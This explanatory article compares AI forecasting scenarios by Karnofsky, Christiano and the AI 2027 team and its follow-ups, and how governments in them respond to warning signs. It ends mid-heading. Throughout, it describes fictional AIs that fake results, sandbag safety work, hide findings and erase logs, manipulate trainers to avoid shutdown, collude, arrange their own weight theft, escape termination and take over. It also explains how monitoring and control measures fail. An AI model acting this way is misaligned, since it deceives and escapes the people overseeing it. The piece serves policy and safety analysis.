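# How AI forecasting scenarios depict government responses to AI warning signs

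## What is an AI forecasting scenario, and why do warnings go unheeded in Karnofsky's?

An AI forecasting scenario is a concrete, step-by-step story of how advanced artificial intelligence might arrive and what companies and governments might do as it does. Writers use scenarios to make their assumptions explicit so that others can dispute them. *AI 2027* (2025), a widely read example by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, follows a fictional American company month by month as it builds AI systems more capable than people. In many scenarios, AI systems show signs of danger and governments respond late, weakly or not at all, though in a few, governments respond well.

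A scenario strings together dozens of claims, whereas a probability forecast makes one, such as a 20 per cent chance of some event by 2030. The whole scenario is therefore far less likely than any single claim in it. Twenty independent claims, each 90 per cent likely, all come true only about 12 per cent of the time. Lifland accepts this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. The team chose a specific account of what its fictional AI wants, and he recalls giving that account a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. He also describes the opposite problem, in which a writer who always picks the most likely next month leaves out drastic events. If something drastic has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, that writer will never include it, though the odds of it happening at least once in two years are slightly better than even.

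Scenarios also differ in whether they try to predict what governments will do. Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to, and Lifland says the team wrote down what it thought most likely on the large questions, including government involvement. *AI 2040*, a 2026 follow-up from the same organisation, the AI Futures Project, is a recommendation, and Kokotajlo told the legal-affairs outlet Lawfare that it assumes the government does what the team advises. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures without any UK policy intervention, so that civil servants can use them to test what a policy would change. It assigns no likelihoods to these futures. A disaster in a scenario like this is therefore not evidence that governments would fail to prevent it.

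### From warning to response

A *warning sign* is any evidence, public or secret, that AI systems are dangerous or beyond their developers' control, such as a worrying test result or an internal memo. A *warning shot* is a warning sign that is an actual harmful or alarming incident but falls short of catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) used the phrase for incidents in which an AI system lies to people, breaks out of a contained environment or takes resources without permission, and humans correct it. The system in these incidents is strong enough to plan but still weak enough to catch. Carlsmith would rather have such incidents early, because weaker systems are easier to stop and researchers and institutions would have more time to work out what the incident means.

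Five steps separate a warning from a response that works:

1. The sign appears.
2. Someone notices it.
3. People believe it, in the sense that they take it as evidence of danger and not as a fault to patch.
4. Someone with power acts.
5. The act is strong enough, and early enough, to make a difference.

Believing a warning is harder than it sounds. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quoted in a reader's comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so an event that alarms one observer looks like a minor bug to another.

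Believing a warning does not guarantee useful action either. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* names two further conditions. The incident must turn people against continued AI development, though it could just as well persuade them to invest more in AI or in defences against it. A detailed policy with well-placed advocates must also be ready beforehand, because governments in a crisis tend to adopt the proposal that is readiest and looks easiest. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that better algorithms, the spread of hardware and the release of dangerous models could each leave a government unable to restrain AI development, and that nobody may be able to tell when the last chance to do so has passed.

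### Karnofsky's story

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out his scenario in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023). He uses a method called *nearcasting*, asking how things would go if transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world as a whole) arrived in a world otherwise much like today's. In January 2023, the world had no treaty on advanced AI and few laws aimed at it, and Karnofsky also assumes that people do little to prepare. Because the story assumes weak government from the start, it would be a mistake to cite it as a finding that governments are weak.

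Karnofsky's scenario begins a few years before transformative AI, with systems that answer customer-service queries. Some give false information about products, explain how to do illegal things, insult people, or refuse to answer reasonable questions. Companies train them to stop. The training works as far as anyone can tell, and some observers conclude that the market ensures safety, since nobody can sell a product that behaves badly.

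Later, AI systems write papers about AI almost on their own and design better chips. Safety research gets the same help but far less money and attention. Companies start giving AIs open-ended tasks, such as designing a car that outsells the current ones, and more serious faults appear. AIs fake data to show that a new algorithm beats the old one, and engineers sometimes use the algorithm for a while before discovering that it improves nothing. AIs told to make money exploit security holes to steal from people's bank accounts. Some manipulate the emotions of the people training them, to get better ratings or to talk them out of a shutdown. Companies respond as they did before, by penalising the behaviour both when it occurs and in simulated situations that might provoke it, and incidents become rarer.

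Recorded incidents would become rarer whether or not the danger had fallen. The number on a company's chart depends on how often its AIs misbehave and how likely people are to catch them. Suppose the AIs commit 1,000 misdeeds a year and people catch half, so the chart shows 500. After a round of training, it shows 40. The AIs might now commit 80 misdeeds, with people still catching half, or 800, with people catching one in twenty. The chart would look the same either way, and training pushes towards both outcomes because it penalises only the misdeeds that people catch. Carlsmith similarly argues that an AI penalised for lying may learn to avoid the lies that people would detect, and that the penalties themselves teach it which lies those are.

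Karnofsky thinks this changes how far ahead the AIs plan. An AI that once stole whenever it could learns to hold back if humans might find out later, and to look for thefts it can get away with permanently. The safest of these is a theft that leaves humans unable to punish anything. He allows that an AI that calculates its chances of being caught could still be useful, provided auditors have a real chance of catching it in real-world use. But an AI's good behaviour under human control is poor evidence of how it will behave once that control is gone, and nobody can run a clean test of how it would behave then. The Government Office for Science also expects more capable systems to be harder to evaluate for safety.

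Karnofsky presents the dispute over the chart as a conversation inside a leading company. Speaker A wants to build a model ten times as big as the state of the art within weeks. Speaker B is afraid of licensing it to military and financial customers. A argues from the chart that incidents have plummeted and that more powerful models have fewer of them, so a big enough model should have none. B answers that the AIs may simply have become more patient. B adds that researchers still cannot read an AI's internal workings, and that after spending a week on one AI that had stolen money, they could not explain why it did so. A asks for proof of danger, but B thinks the company should have to show that the risk is low before it goes on.

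Government first enters the story when B proposes that the company lobby for rules binding every developer. A dismisses the idea, arguing that other countries would catch up with the United States, no authoritarian leader would keep to the rules, and competitors would race ahead while the company was lobbying. B then says that if foreign rivals are the worry, the company should at least make its models hard for a foreign spy to steal. A refuses that too, because serious security would slow the company down. This refusal weakens A's case. It shows that A won't accept any delay and that foreign rivals are only the most respectable reason to give, since someone who feared them above all would accept a delay to protect the models.

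Still, A's reasoning has a formal counterpart. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence as a game between a leader and a follower. A disaster harms both players equally, so the harm cancels out when a player compares leading with following. A warning shot that convinces everyone the disaster would be worse than they thought doesn't change that comparison, and a player who trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a reason to speed up. Only a change in the payoffs, such as legal liability, slows the race. This result assumes that the disaster hurts both players equally and that second place is worth almost nothing. Where both assumptions hold, A is right that one company's restraint achieves little, and B is right to want a rule that covers everybody.

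Karnofsky agrees with B about the remedy, which he compares to the Clean Air Act. No car maker will delay its products to cut pollution, but once the law requires it of all of them, cutting pollution is part of staying in business. He imagines companies first binding themselves to safety standards, governments then writing the standards into regulations and treaties, and states watching for large projects that evade them, much as the United States watches for nuclear programmes. None of this happens in the story, because the company never asks a government to act. The evidence stays in incident reports and with a few researchers, and the people who hear the warning, none of them government officials, don't believe it.

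Similar arguments recur in many places, and people mostly keep building. AIs come to manage large companies' finances and fleets of military drones, and they work with politicians to propose and debate laws, so the institutions that would have to restrain AI now depend on it. The warning signs then become intense. Methods for reading an AI's internals improve, and a randomly chosen system often seems to want as much power as it can get without humans noticing. An AI robs a bank after the bank's security AIs switch off the protections, and investigators suspect that the AIs colluded in code. An obscure party devoted to AI rights takes over a small country, and many people believe that AIs bribed or manipulated its members. Companies run huge numbers of AI servers and robot factories whose purpose nobody can explain.

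Many people around the world now call for an immediate halt. Others say that the incidents are anomalies and that their own country has to stay ahead, or they dispute the readings. Some of them point out that humans want power too, and that most humans don't try to take over the world. Karnofsky attributes the failure mainly to speed. By the time anyone has diagnosed an incident, developers have replaced the AI behind it with a much better one, and AI's share of the economy has grown again. Much of the public believes the warnings, but a halt would still come too late. AIs then openly run companies, and later countries, and humans permanently lose control.

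Karnofsky considers it very unlikely that the details of his scenario will match the future, and he says his argument for worrying about misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, is far from conclusive. He also thinks progress could accelerate so sharply that the world would get fewer warnings than he describes. He included so many to show that even strong warnings might not be enough.

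A few months later Karnofsky wrote a counterpart, *Success without dignity* (2023), in which the world prepares just as little but may still avoid an AI takeover with some luck. In one version, AIs that behave as intended help researchers produce a decisive demonstration of danger, then help persuade policymakers to set up a strict system of standards and monitoring. The demonstration settles the argument over the evidence, which continues until the end in the failure story. Karnofsky puts the chance of avoiding a takeover with this little preparation above 10 per cent, so he does not see the failure story as the only possible outcome.

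### Would people really carry on?

Carlsmith quotes an objection from the researcher Ben Garfinkel that he finds too optimistic: if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably they won't keep building systems that fail in horrible and confusing ways. Carlsmith replies that people can notice a problem without solving it, and that some apparent solutions will only hide it. More capable systems will also give fewer warnings, since they can better predict what humans will catch, and people may then conclude that the early trouble came from a lack of intelligence. Some developers will go ahead in full knowledge of the problem, because they rate the risk lower or want the profit, which puts pressure on cautious developers to follow. He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in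 1896, the issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a consensus formed in the 1980s, but emissions kept rising. He admits the comparison is loose, because harm from AI could be quicker and much easier to trace to its source.

Another objection is that ordinary engineering precautions would prevent several of Karnofsky's incidents. A company worried about faked data could have an ordinary program test each proposed algorithm and paste the measured results into the paper, so that the AI never handles the numbers. A company that wants to trade on an AI's predictions could give the AI no means of moving money. But these precautions take time, and if AIs do better work the less they are restricted, with no visible harm, companies will start to see each check as a waste. The strength of this reply probably depends on the law. If the owner of a robbed bank account can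 sue the company whose AI robbed it, the checks pay for themselves. But this kind of liability covers only harms that somebody discovers, which training already suppresses.

### A society that responds better

Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) grants the objectors most of what they want. Christiano, an alignment researcher, deliberately wrote a story in which society handles AI more competently than he expects, the technical problem is somewhat harder and the outcome is worse. ("Outer" alignment concerns whether the goal that developers train for is the one people really want.)

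Early AIs cheat in Karnofsky's scenario too. An AI financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and drones in a war game surrender a city while corrupting the communications that would have revealed it. Governments repeatedly notice the warning signs, believe them and act. Regulators shut down the fraudulent fund. Developers penalise any success that later turns out to be fake, and people add auditors for the auditors and a hundred cameras for every one that somebody might tamper with. When drones begin to threaten cities, governments pass rules that make attacks traceable to an owner, and the attacks stop. States also sign treaties, which seem to work, since nobody is dying.

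The fixes still fail because each one relies on something people can already measure. As AIs design the factories, the sensors and the enforcement, humans can no longer judge any of it except by its reported results, and the AIs have learned to make the reports look good. For a time, watchdog AIs explain real dangers and people act on the warnings. Eventually nobody can tell a true alarm from a false one, and the public stops responding. Humans could still switch the whole system off at an intermediate stage, but a country that did so alone would give up its military standing, and governments strongly prefer rules that don't make them less competitive. In the end, the AIs take over the sensors and data centres without leaving a trace in any report, and they stop or kill the people who try to intervene.

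Karnofsky's and Christiano's stories differ most in what a government would have needed. In Karnofsky's, a binding rule at the time of A and B's argument might have been enough. In Christiano's, the rules exist and work on every harm that shows up, but officials have no way to learn about the rest. Christiano doubts that society would be this competent and unified, and he thinks a likely alternative is a messier breakdown, with AIs committing fraud everywhere while people shout at each other. His story centres on the roughly three years in which the world goes from slightly strange to beyond human understanding, which feels a bit fast to him. A much slower course would scare him significantly less, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

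## What does the US government do in AI 2027 after the misalignment memo leaks?

In *AI 2027*, the US government learns from a newspaper that the leading AI company may have lost control of its best system. It responds by joining the company's management through a committee of executives and officials, which votes on whether to keep using the system. The story has two endings, one for each result of the vote.

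Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Besides Lifland and Larsen, the team included Romeo Dean, who forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts in a livelier style. They wrote the story one period at a time by asking what would happen next. They repeatedly finished a draft, scrapped it and started over. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

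The title names the year the team thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI even odds of arriving, were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the group wrote after several newspapers treated 2027 as a confident prediction.

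### Warnings before the memo

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain uses its AIs mainly to speed up its own research, so each one helps build a better successor. During 2027 this becomes an *intelligence explosion*, a period of very fast AI progress driven by the AIs' own research. In January, OpenBrain's safety team finds that its newest system, Agent-2, might be able to copy itself onto other servers and survive there if it escaped. Only about 200 OpenBrain staff, 50 government officials and a number of Chinese spies know everything Agent-2 can do.

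OpenBrain briefs the executive branch in February, because by then hardly anyone else could stop the company. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect Congress and the courts to be too slow, too poorly informed, and too divided or deferential to the President to do so. The officials care most about Agent-2's hacking ability. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but advisers from the technology industry persuade the President not to, and he only adds security requirements to the company's defence contract. China then steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage.

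By May, the government requires security clearances for everyone working on OpenBrain's models. Some employees who sympathise with AI safety are pushed out in the process, for fear they might become whistleblowers. OpenBrain has agreed to show Britain's AI safety institute its models before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the British don't see the models it uses internally.

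In July, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of its next system. An outside evaluator has already trained a copy further on public data about biological weapons and found it alarmingly good at helping amateurs design them. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. OpenBrain releases the model anyway because it resists attempts to trick it into breaking its rules and should be safe on the company's own servers. This requires a lot of trust in OpenBrain's security, since foreign spies stole one of its models five months earlier, although it has since cut many of the connections a thief would need. Rival companies ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the President now supports OpenBrain.

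In August, the President wonders whether the AIs are on America's side and whether it is safe to connect them to military command systems. OpenBrain tells him that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient. The White House tightens chip export controls, restricts OpenBrain's internet connections and wiretaps its employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. It also asks a small group of officials to plan for an AI going rogue. The officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for any data centre where something suspicious turns up. Chinese diplomats raise the idea of an arms control treaty, without success.

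Nearly all of these measures are meant to stop other people from getting the AI. They make sense against theft and terrorism but do nothing if the AI itself is the danger, and the secrecy means fewer people could notice that danger. The shutdown system is the exception, but it works only if someone decides that what they have seen is suspicious enough to use it. Nobody uses it in September, although researchers see a good deal that is suspicious.

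### The memo and the leak

By the time the memo leaks, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more than honesty, and it treats OpenBrain's rules as annoying constraints. Its job is to design its successor, which it plans to make loyal to Agent-4.

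In AI 2027, two findings suggest that OpenBrain's model Agent-4 is misaligned. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research tasks. Noise should make them worse, so Agent-4 has probably been underperforming on purpose. Tools that read its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. Neither finding is conclusive, partly because the tools give false alarms. OpenBrain has also deliberately built misaligned models and found that they can stay misaligned through training undetected. The company's methods could therefore miss a scheming AI, but this doesn't show that Agent-4 is one.

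The worried researchers write an internal memo laying out the evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. The safety team wants to freeze Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 design a replacement that humans can understand, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible, however, that nobody would catch an AI like Agent-4, in which case there would be no memo to leak.

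In October, a whistleblower, whom Lifland described on AXRP as someone who quits after the company decides to carry on, gives the memo to the *New York Times*. The newspaper reports the signs of misalignment along with Agent-4's ability to help build bioweapons, persuade people and do most white-collar jobs. The public, which already disliked AI, is furious, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots encourage the anger. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority, some because of jobs and others because of misalignment. Twenty per cent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AGI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

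The White House fears both the AI and how powerful OpenBrain has become. It expands its contract with the company to create the Oversight Committee, a joint management body of company leaders and government representatives. It considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts but backs down when employees protest. It then tells the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control and that the government has now established oversight.

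Despite the anger in Congress, no new law restrains the company. The committee gets its authority from a contract, and its members include executives whose project is under suspicion. The arrangement's one advantage is that the researchers who wrote the memo finally get to brief people who can stop Agent-4.

### The case for and against stopping

The researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on an AI that may be working against it. They warn that if OpenBrain keeps trusting Agent-4, there is a serious chance of an AI takeover.

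Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. They say that to keep the lead while slowing down, the government would have to sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty, and they consider both options extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

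Agent-4's speed limits how long the committee can deliberate. OpenBrain's methods for training AI now improve about as much in a week as human researchers would improve them in a year. If the committee let Agent-4 keep working during a two-month inquiry, OpenBrain would complete about nine years of research at that rate, and the findings would concern a system it had long since replaced. If the committee stopped the work for two months instead, DeepCent would roughly catch up.

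The nine years is an upper limit because it assumes the pace holds. Kokotajlo and colleagues say OpenBrain will soon reach the limits of the Agent-4 approach, since faster research also uses up the available improvements sooner. If human researchers would have run out of ideas after five to ten years, AIs doing a year's work each week would run out after five to ten weeks. Better algorithms also account for only about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, which companies can't build 50 times faster.

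The claim that a treaty is unlikely is the weakest part of the case for continuing. Chinese diplomats asked about one in August, and China has just joined the call for a pause. A treaty is unlikely partly because the US government has shown little interest in one. Still, each side would need a way to check that the other had stopped, and in October nobody has one ready.

### If the committee votes to continue

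In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain amends its written rules for the AI and retrains it a little. The warning signs disappear, much as they do in Karnofsky's story, but the misalignment remains. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and from then on the AIs make sure their overseers see only reassuring evidence. The safety team writes more urgent memos, and the company ignores them.

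By November, DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears that the United States could use its AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most of the American public wants to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders argue against stopping while America is winning and its lead is growing, and the President agrees. In October, the argument against slowing down was that America's lead was too small to risk, so it is hard to see what size of lead would have persuaded them to stop.

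Senior officials soon rely on Agent-5 for daily advice. It persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI persuades Beijing of the same about the US. Both countries let AIs run enormous new factories. In 2029, the two governments sign a peace agreement that their AIs secretly designed to benefit themselves. In 2030, the AI that now runs both countries' systems kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

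Lifland puts the point of no return in late 2027, more than two years before the killing. Between those dates, the government sees cures for diseases, rising tax revenue and an end to the arms race. The people who predicted disaster are mocked because no disaster has happened.

### If the committee votes to slow down

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, driven by public pressure and its members' own fears. It leaves Agent-4 running at first, but OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that the copies use to coordinate. They then have to write to each other in English, which weaker AIs and humans can read. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, making the team about five times as large.

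The researchers take saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each the same questions about its research. Unable to coordinate their answers, the copies contradict each other. The researchers find that Agent-4 has largely worked out how to interpret an AI's internal workings, and has hidden its discoveries so that it could use them to make the next system loyal to itself. This convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down. The company goes back to older models and builds Safer-1, which reasons in plain English that humans can follow. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but anyone reading its reasoning would notice a plot. It speeds up research about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

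The inquiry takes weeks, and OpenBrain loses its lead as a result. In November, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to close the AI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times what DeepCent has. The companies could have fought this in court, but their leaders cooperate in exchange for a place in the merged project.

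The "slowdown" ending involves much less international restraint than its name suggests. In December, diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate, but they agree on nothing because neither country trusts the other to keep its word. Meanwhile, OpenBrain builds Safer-2, which is properly aligned, and then more powerful successors. By February 2028, the President has chosen to race for outright victory over China. The two countries agree to a treaty only in July, after American and Chinese AIs negotiate it between themselves. The Chinese AI is misaligned and betrays its own government for a share of the resources in space. The published terms look generous to both countries, which begin replacing their chips with ones that can run only AIs bound by the treaty. Two years later, protests and an AI-assisted coup bring down the Chinese Communist Party, and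 most countries join a world government that the United States clearly controls.

The government has dealt with the warning about Agent-4, but the October fear of too much power in too few hands has come true in another form. The Oversight Committee, now made up of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, holds the real power. Kokotajlo and colleagues told Lawfare that the committee ends up in control because it decides what goals the AIs have. During the 2028 election, an opposition candidate asks for Congress to take charge of the AIs, and the Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow. The committee gives both candidates the same AI help, and the Vice President wins. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think this arrangement can last, and they consider two outcomes plausible. Either the members hand their power to democratic institutions,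 perhaps after some of them alert Congress or the press, or they use the AIs to end democracy for good.

### Why so much depends on one vote

One ending would become the other if just two of the ten committee members switched sides. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander argues that if AI develops this fast, there will be no time for a grassroots campaign or safety legislation, so the outcome depends on a few people inside the company. He hardly expects the national security establishment to object. The leak matters in the story because it puts public pressure on those few people while the decision is still open. Alexander thinks that forcing companies to publish their safety arguments could help a lot, because hundreds of people could then check them instead of tens.

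The committee's vote on stopping Agent-4 would matter less if several companies were equally advanced, since stopping it would leave rival American AIs running. The AI 2027 team started writing in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely. He suspects the government might still come to rely on a single company's AI, in which case a committee at that company would keep much of its importance.

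The speed of AI progress matters even more. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything within about a year, so a two-month inquiry takes up a sixth of that period. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the change could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. If it took five years, the same inquiry would take up a thirtieth of the period, and a committee that voted the wrong way in October would probably have time to see new evidence and vote again. AI 2027 warns that its forecast becomes much more uncertain after 2026, when AIs begin to speed up AI research, and more uncertain again once AIs are more capable than people. It compares predicting what such an AI would do to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

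A vote to slow down also saves people only if researchers can solve the remaining technical problem in a few months. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write a version in which the researchers needed longer, but couldn't find realistic-seeming political assumptions that gave them the time. All the authors agree that the people in the slowdown ending couldn't be very confident of success.

*AI 2027* says its slowdown ending is not a recommendation, although it favors slowing down when the committee votes on whether to do so. The ending shows what it considers the most likely way for humans to stay in control from that point, which is to muddle through with a good deal of luck and with decent people winning the power struggles. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 proposal from the same team, calls for the United States and China to agree on a verified slowdown before they reach this point.

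## What happens in the scenarios where governments act on the warnings?

In two scenarios from 2026, the US government does better than it does in *AI 2027*. In one, the President orders a dangerous AI shut down within weeks of the leaked memo, but the AI escapes. In the other, the United States and China agree to slow down before anyone has built such an AI.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reruns AI 2027 with different assumptions. Its author, who signs the commentary as Steven, wrote it during MATS, a research training programme, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events. OpenBrain now has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. Agent-4, the subject of the memo, now fights back when people try to switch it off. Kokotajlo admits that letting Agent-4 give up so easily was a flaw in the original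 story. Steven also makes the government somewhat more competent and the technical problem slightly easier, but keeps the 2027 calendar.

### Four deaths in intensive care

The three companies compete for customers and investors as well as for research results, so they sell their best AIs sooner. In May and June 2027, they release agents that can do much of the work of software engineers and other remote workers. Unemployment jumps, and the public turns against AI.

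A hospital network uses Neuro-2, NeuroMorph's model, to update a software library for its automatic medication dispensers. Neuro-2 makes the code faster by removing a rarely triggered safety check. Weeks later, the dispensers give extra doses at busy times, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find in the logs that Neuro-2 had identified a possible overdose, went ahead and didn't tell the engineers. Its training had rewarded speed and had never included the conditions that caused the deaths.

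Protests break out in several states. NeuroMorph withdraws the model, and the White House puts more federal staff into oversight posts at all three companies. Congress passes a law requiring AI companies to give the Department of Energy the weights of their most advanced models for national security evaluations. It also authorises $1.5 billion for research into reading AIs' internal workings and keeping AIs under control.

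This warning is unusually easy to believe, because there are dead patients, a company to blame and a log showing what information the AI had. Congress has also long been debating the bill, so it has a policy ready. One reader of the scenario objected that four deaths would be in the news for a day and that it would take about 10,000 deaths to change anything. But in the story, people are already angry about lost jobs and about suicides linked to AI, and the deaths bring that anger to a head.

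The law still leaves the companies free to race. The incident leads to the most reform at NeuroMorph, the company that caused it. NeuroMorph finds that its AIs had seemed to cheat less largely because they had become better at hiding it, as in Karnofsky's story, and it raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4 to 9 per cent. OpenBrain, which had nothing to do with the deaths, uses 3 per cent for safety and pulls further ahead. By September, it has Agent-4, the most dangerous system.

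### Two AIs test each other

When the memo about Agent-4 reaches the *New York Times* on 10 October, some people dismiss it as science fiction. The administration wants more evidence. The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, Elaris's best model, to test each other for misalignment, because officials can't assume Elara-3 is trustworthy either.

The Department of Energy runs isolated copies of both models so that they can't collude, and gives each the other's complete memories and logs. In a week, the two AIs run hundreds of tests that human researchers would have taken months to devise. They decode memories, give each other tasks while watching for sabotage, and look for signs of deliberate deception in each other's internal activity.

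Elara-3 is aligned and becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its own logs, and it draws attention to everything suspicious Elara-3 has done. Although the human scientists find the results ambiguous, they conclude that a misaligned model this capable could probably protect its goals from further training. Making it safe would therefore mean starting again with a new model.

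The White House decides that it can't keep running an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy of Agent-4. The government acts without conclusive proof, whereas executives in AI 2027 used inconclusive evidence as a reason to carry on. The decision is easier because Elara-3 can keep working under strict controls, but the United States still loses its lead over China.

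### Why the shutdown doesn't contain Agent-4

By the time the order comes in late October, a copy of Agent-4 is already in China. OpenBrain's researchers circulate their memo internally at the end of September. Agent-4 sees that it might soon lose its position and, since it does much of OpenBrain's security work, lets the next Chinese attempt to steal its weights succeed. The theft happens before the leak, so even if the President had ordered a shutdown on the day the *Times* published, it would have been too late. To act in time, the government needed to see the memo in September, and a law about handing over weights would not have required OpenBrain to share it.

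DeepCent gives the stolen copy to its own AI, Deep-1, to study. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and the two secretly cooperate. When the Americans publish a redacted version of their test results, Chinese researchers rely on Deep-1 to help interpret them. Most experts remain unsure but lean towards thinking Washington shut Agent-4 down for refusing to serve American ambitions. DeepCent freezes its copies as a precaution, but by then Agent-4 has copied itself to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world.

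On 5 November, Agent-4 posts its weights publicly, then writes to leaders in several dozen countries, offering to help them stand up to the United States. The US government quickly threatens sanctions against any country that hosts Agent-4, and offers 15 per cent of America's AI computing power to countries that let US inspectors into their large data centres. It opens its own data centres to foreign inspectors in return, and gives its closest allies votes on some of the most important decisions about American AI.

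More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse. Borrowed computing power would leave them dependent on the United States, whereas they can run Agent-4 themselves. They also have some reason to doubt the evidence, because the public report is redacted and the AI that accused Agent-4 belongs to the country that wants it banned. Agent-4 makes itself more useful to these governments by secretly helping criminals and then offering to fight crime.

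In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. Agent-4 and the Chinese AI, now called Deep-2, control or can hack many countries' weapons, but they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. Instead, they offer Elara-3 a deal in which they would leave Earth alone in return for three quarters of the resources in space.

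Elara-3 tells the White House about a bargain with two parts, a public treaty halting AI development and a secret division of space. The White House accepts, but other governments hear only about the treaty. Early in 2028, countries shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power to enforce it. The three AIs then build a fourth, Consensus-1, which enforces both parts of the bargain. Humans survive and grow rich under a US-led world government, but they lose most of what they might have had beyond Earth.

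Kokotajlo finds these events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. Steven thinks the treaty could plausibly collapse into world war instead, and he chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to model. Humanity's survival in the scenario is therefore not a prediction about what competent officials can achieve. It also depends on Elaris having built an aligned AI in time, and Steven is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

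### Plan A, a recommendation written as a story

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026 with Larsen as lead author, has governments act much earlier. Without government action, companies in this scenario would build superintelligence, AI better than the best humans at everything, in 2030. A deal between the United States and China delays it until 2040. AI Futures Project considers the plan "plausible enough to aim for".

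The Plan A scenario is a recommendation, so it assumes that the US government takes the team's advice. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that all other countries in the scenario follow their own interests, even when that means trying to thwart America. China's reaction and the effects of the deal are therefore meant as realistic predictions.

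The group wrote its policy as a story to apply a method it calls *scenario scrutiny*. Someone with a proposal describes in detail a plausible future in which people adopt it and it works, then looks for the point where the story stops being believable. For example, a person who wants one company to pause for six months has to say what its competitors do in the second month. The team thinks most AI proposals turn out to be messier or less likely to work than their supporters admit, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the scenario and its supplements. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that people who expect to muddle through should do the same exercise, since muddling through might look like AI 2027.

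One of the method's checks is whether a plan works only if a powerful actor goes against its own incentives. In a reply to readers, AI Futures Project says this counts against a plan but doesn't rule it out if there is a good argument that the actor would behave that way. Plan A applies this check to China but not to the US government. The exercise can therefore show whether the deal would work if a president wanted it, but not that a president would want it.

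### How the two countries reach a deal

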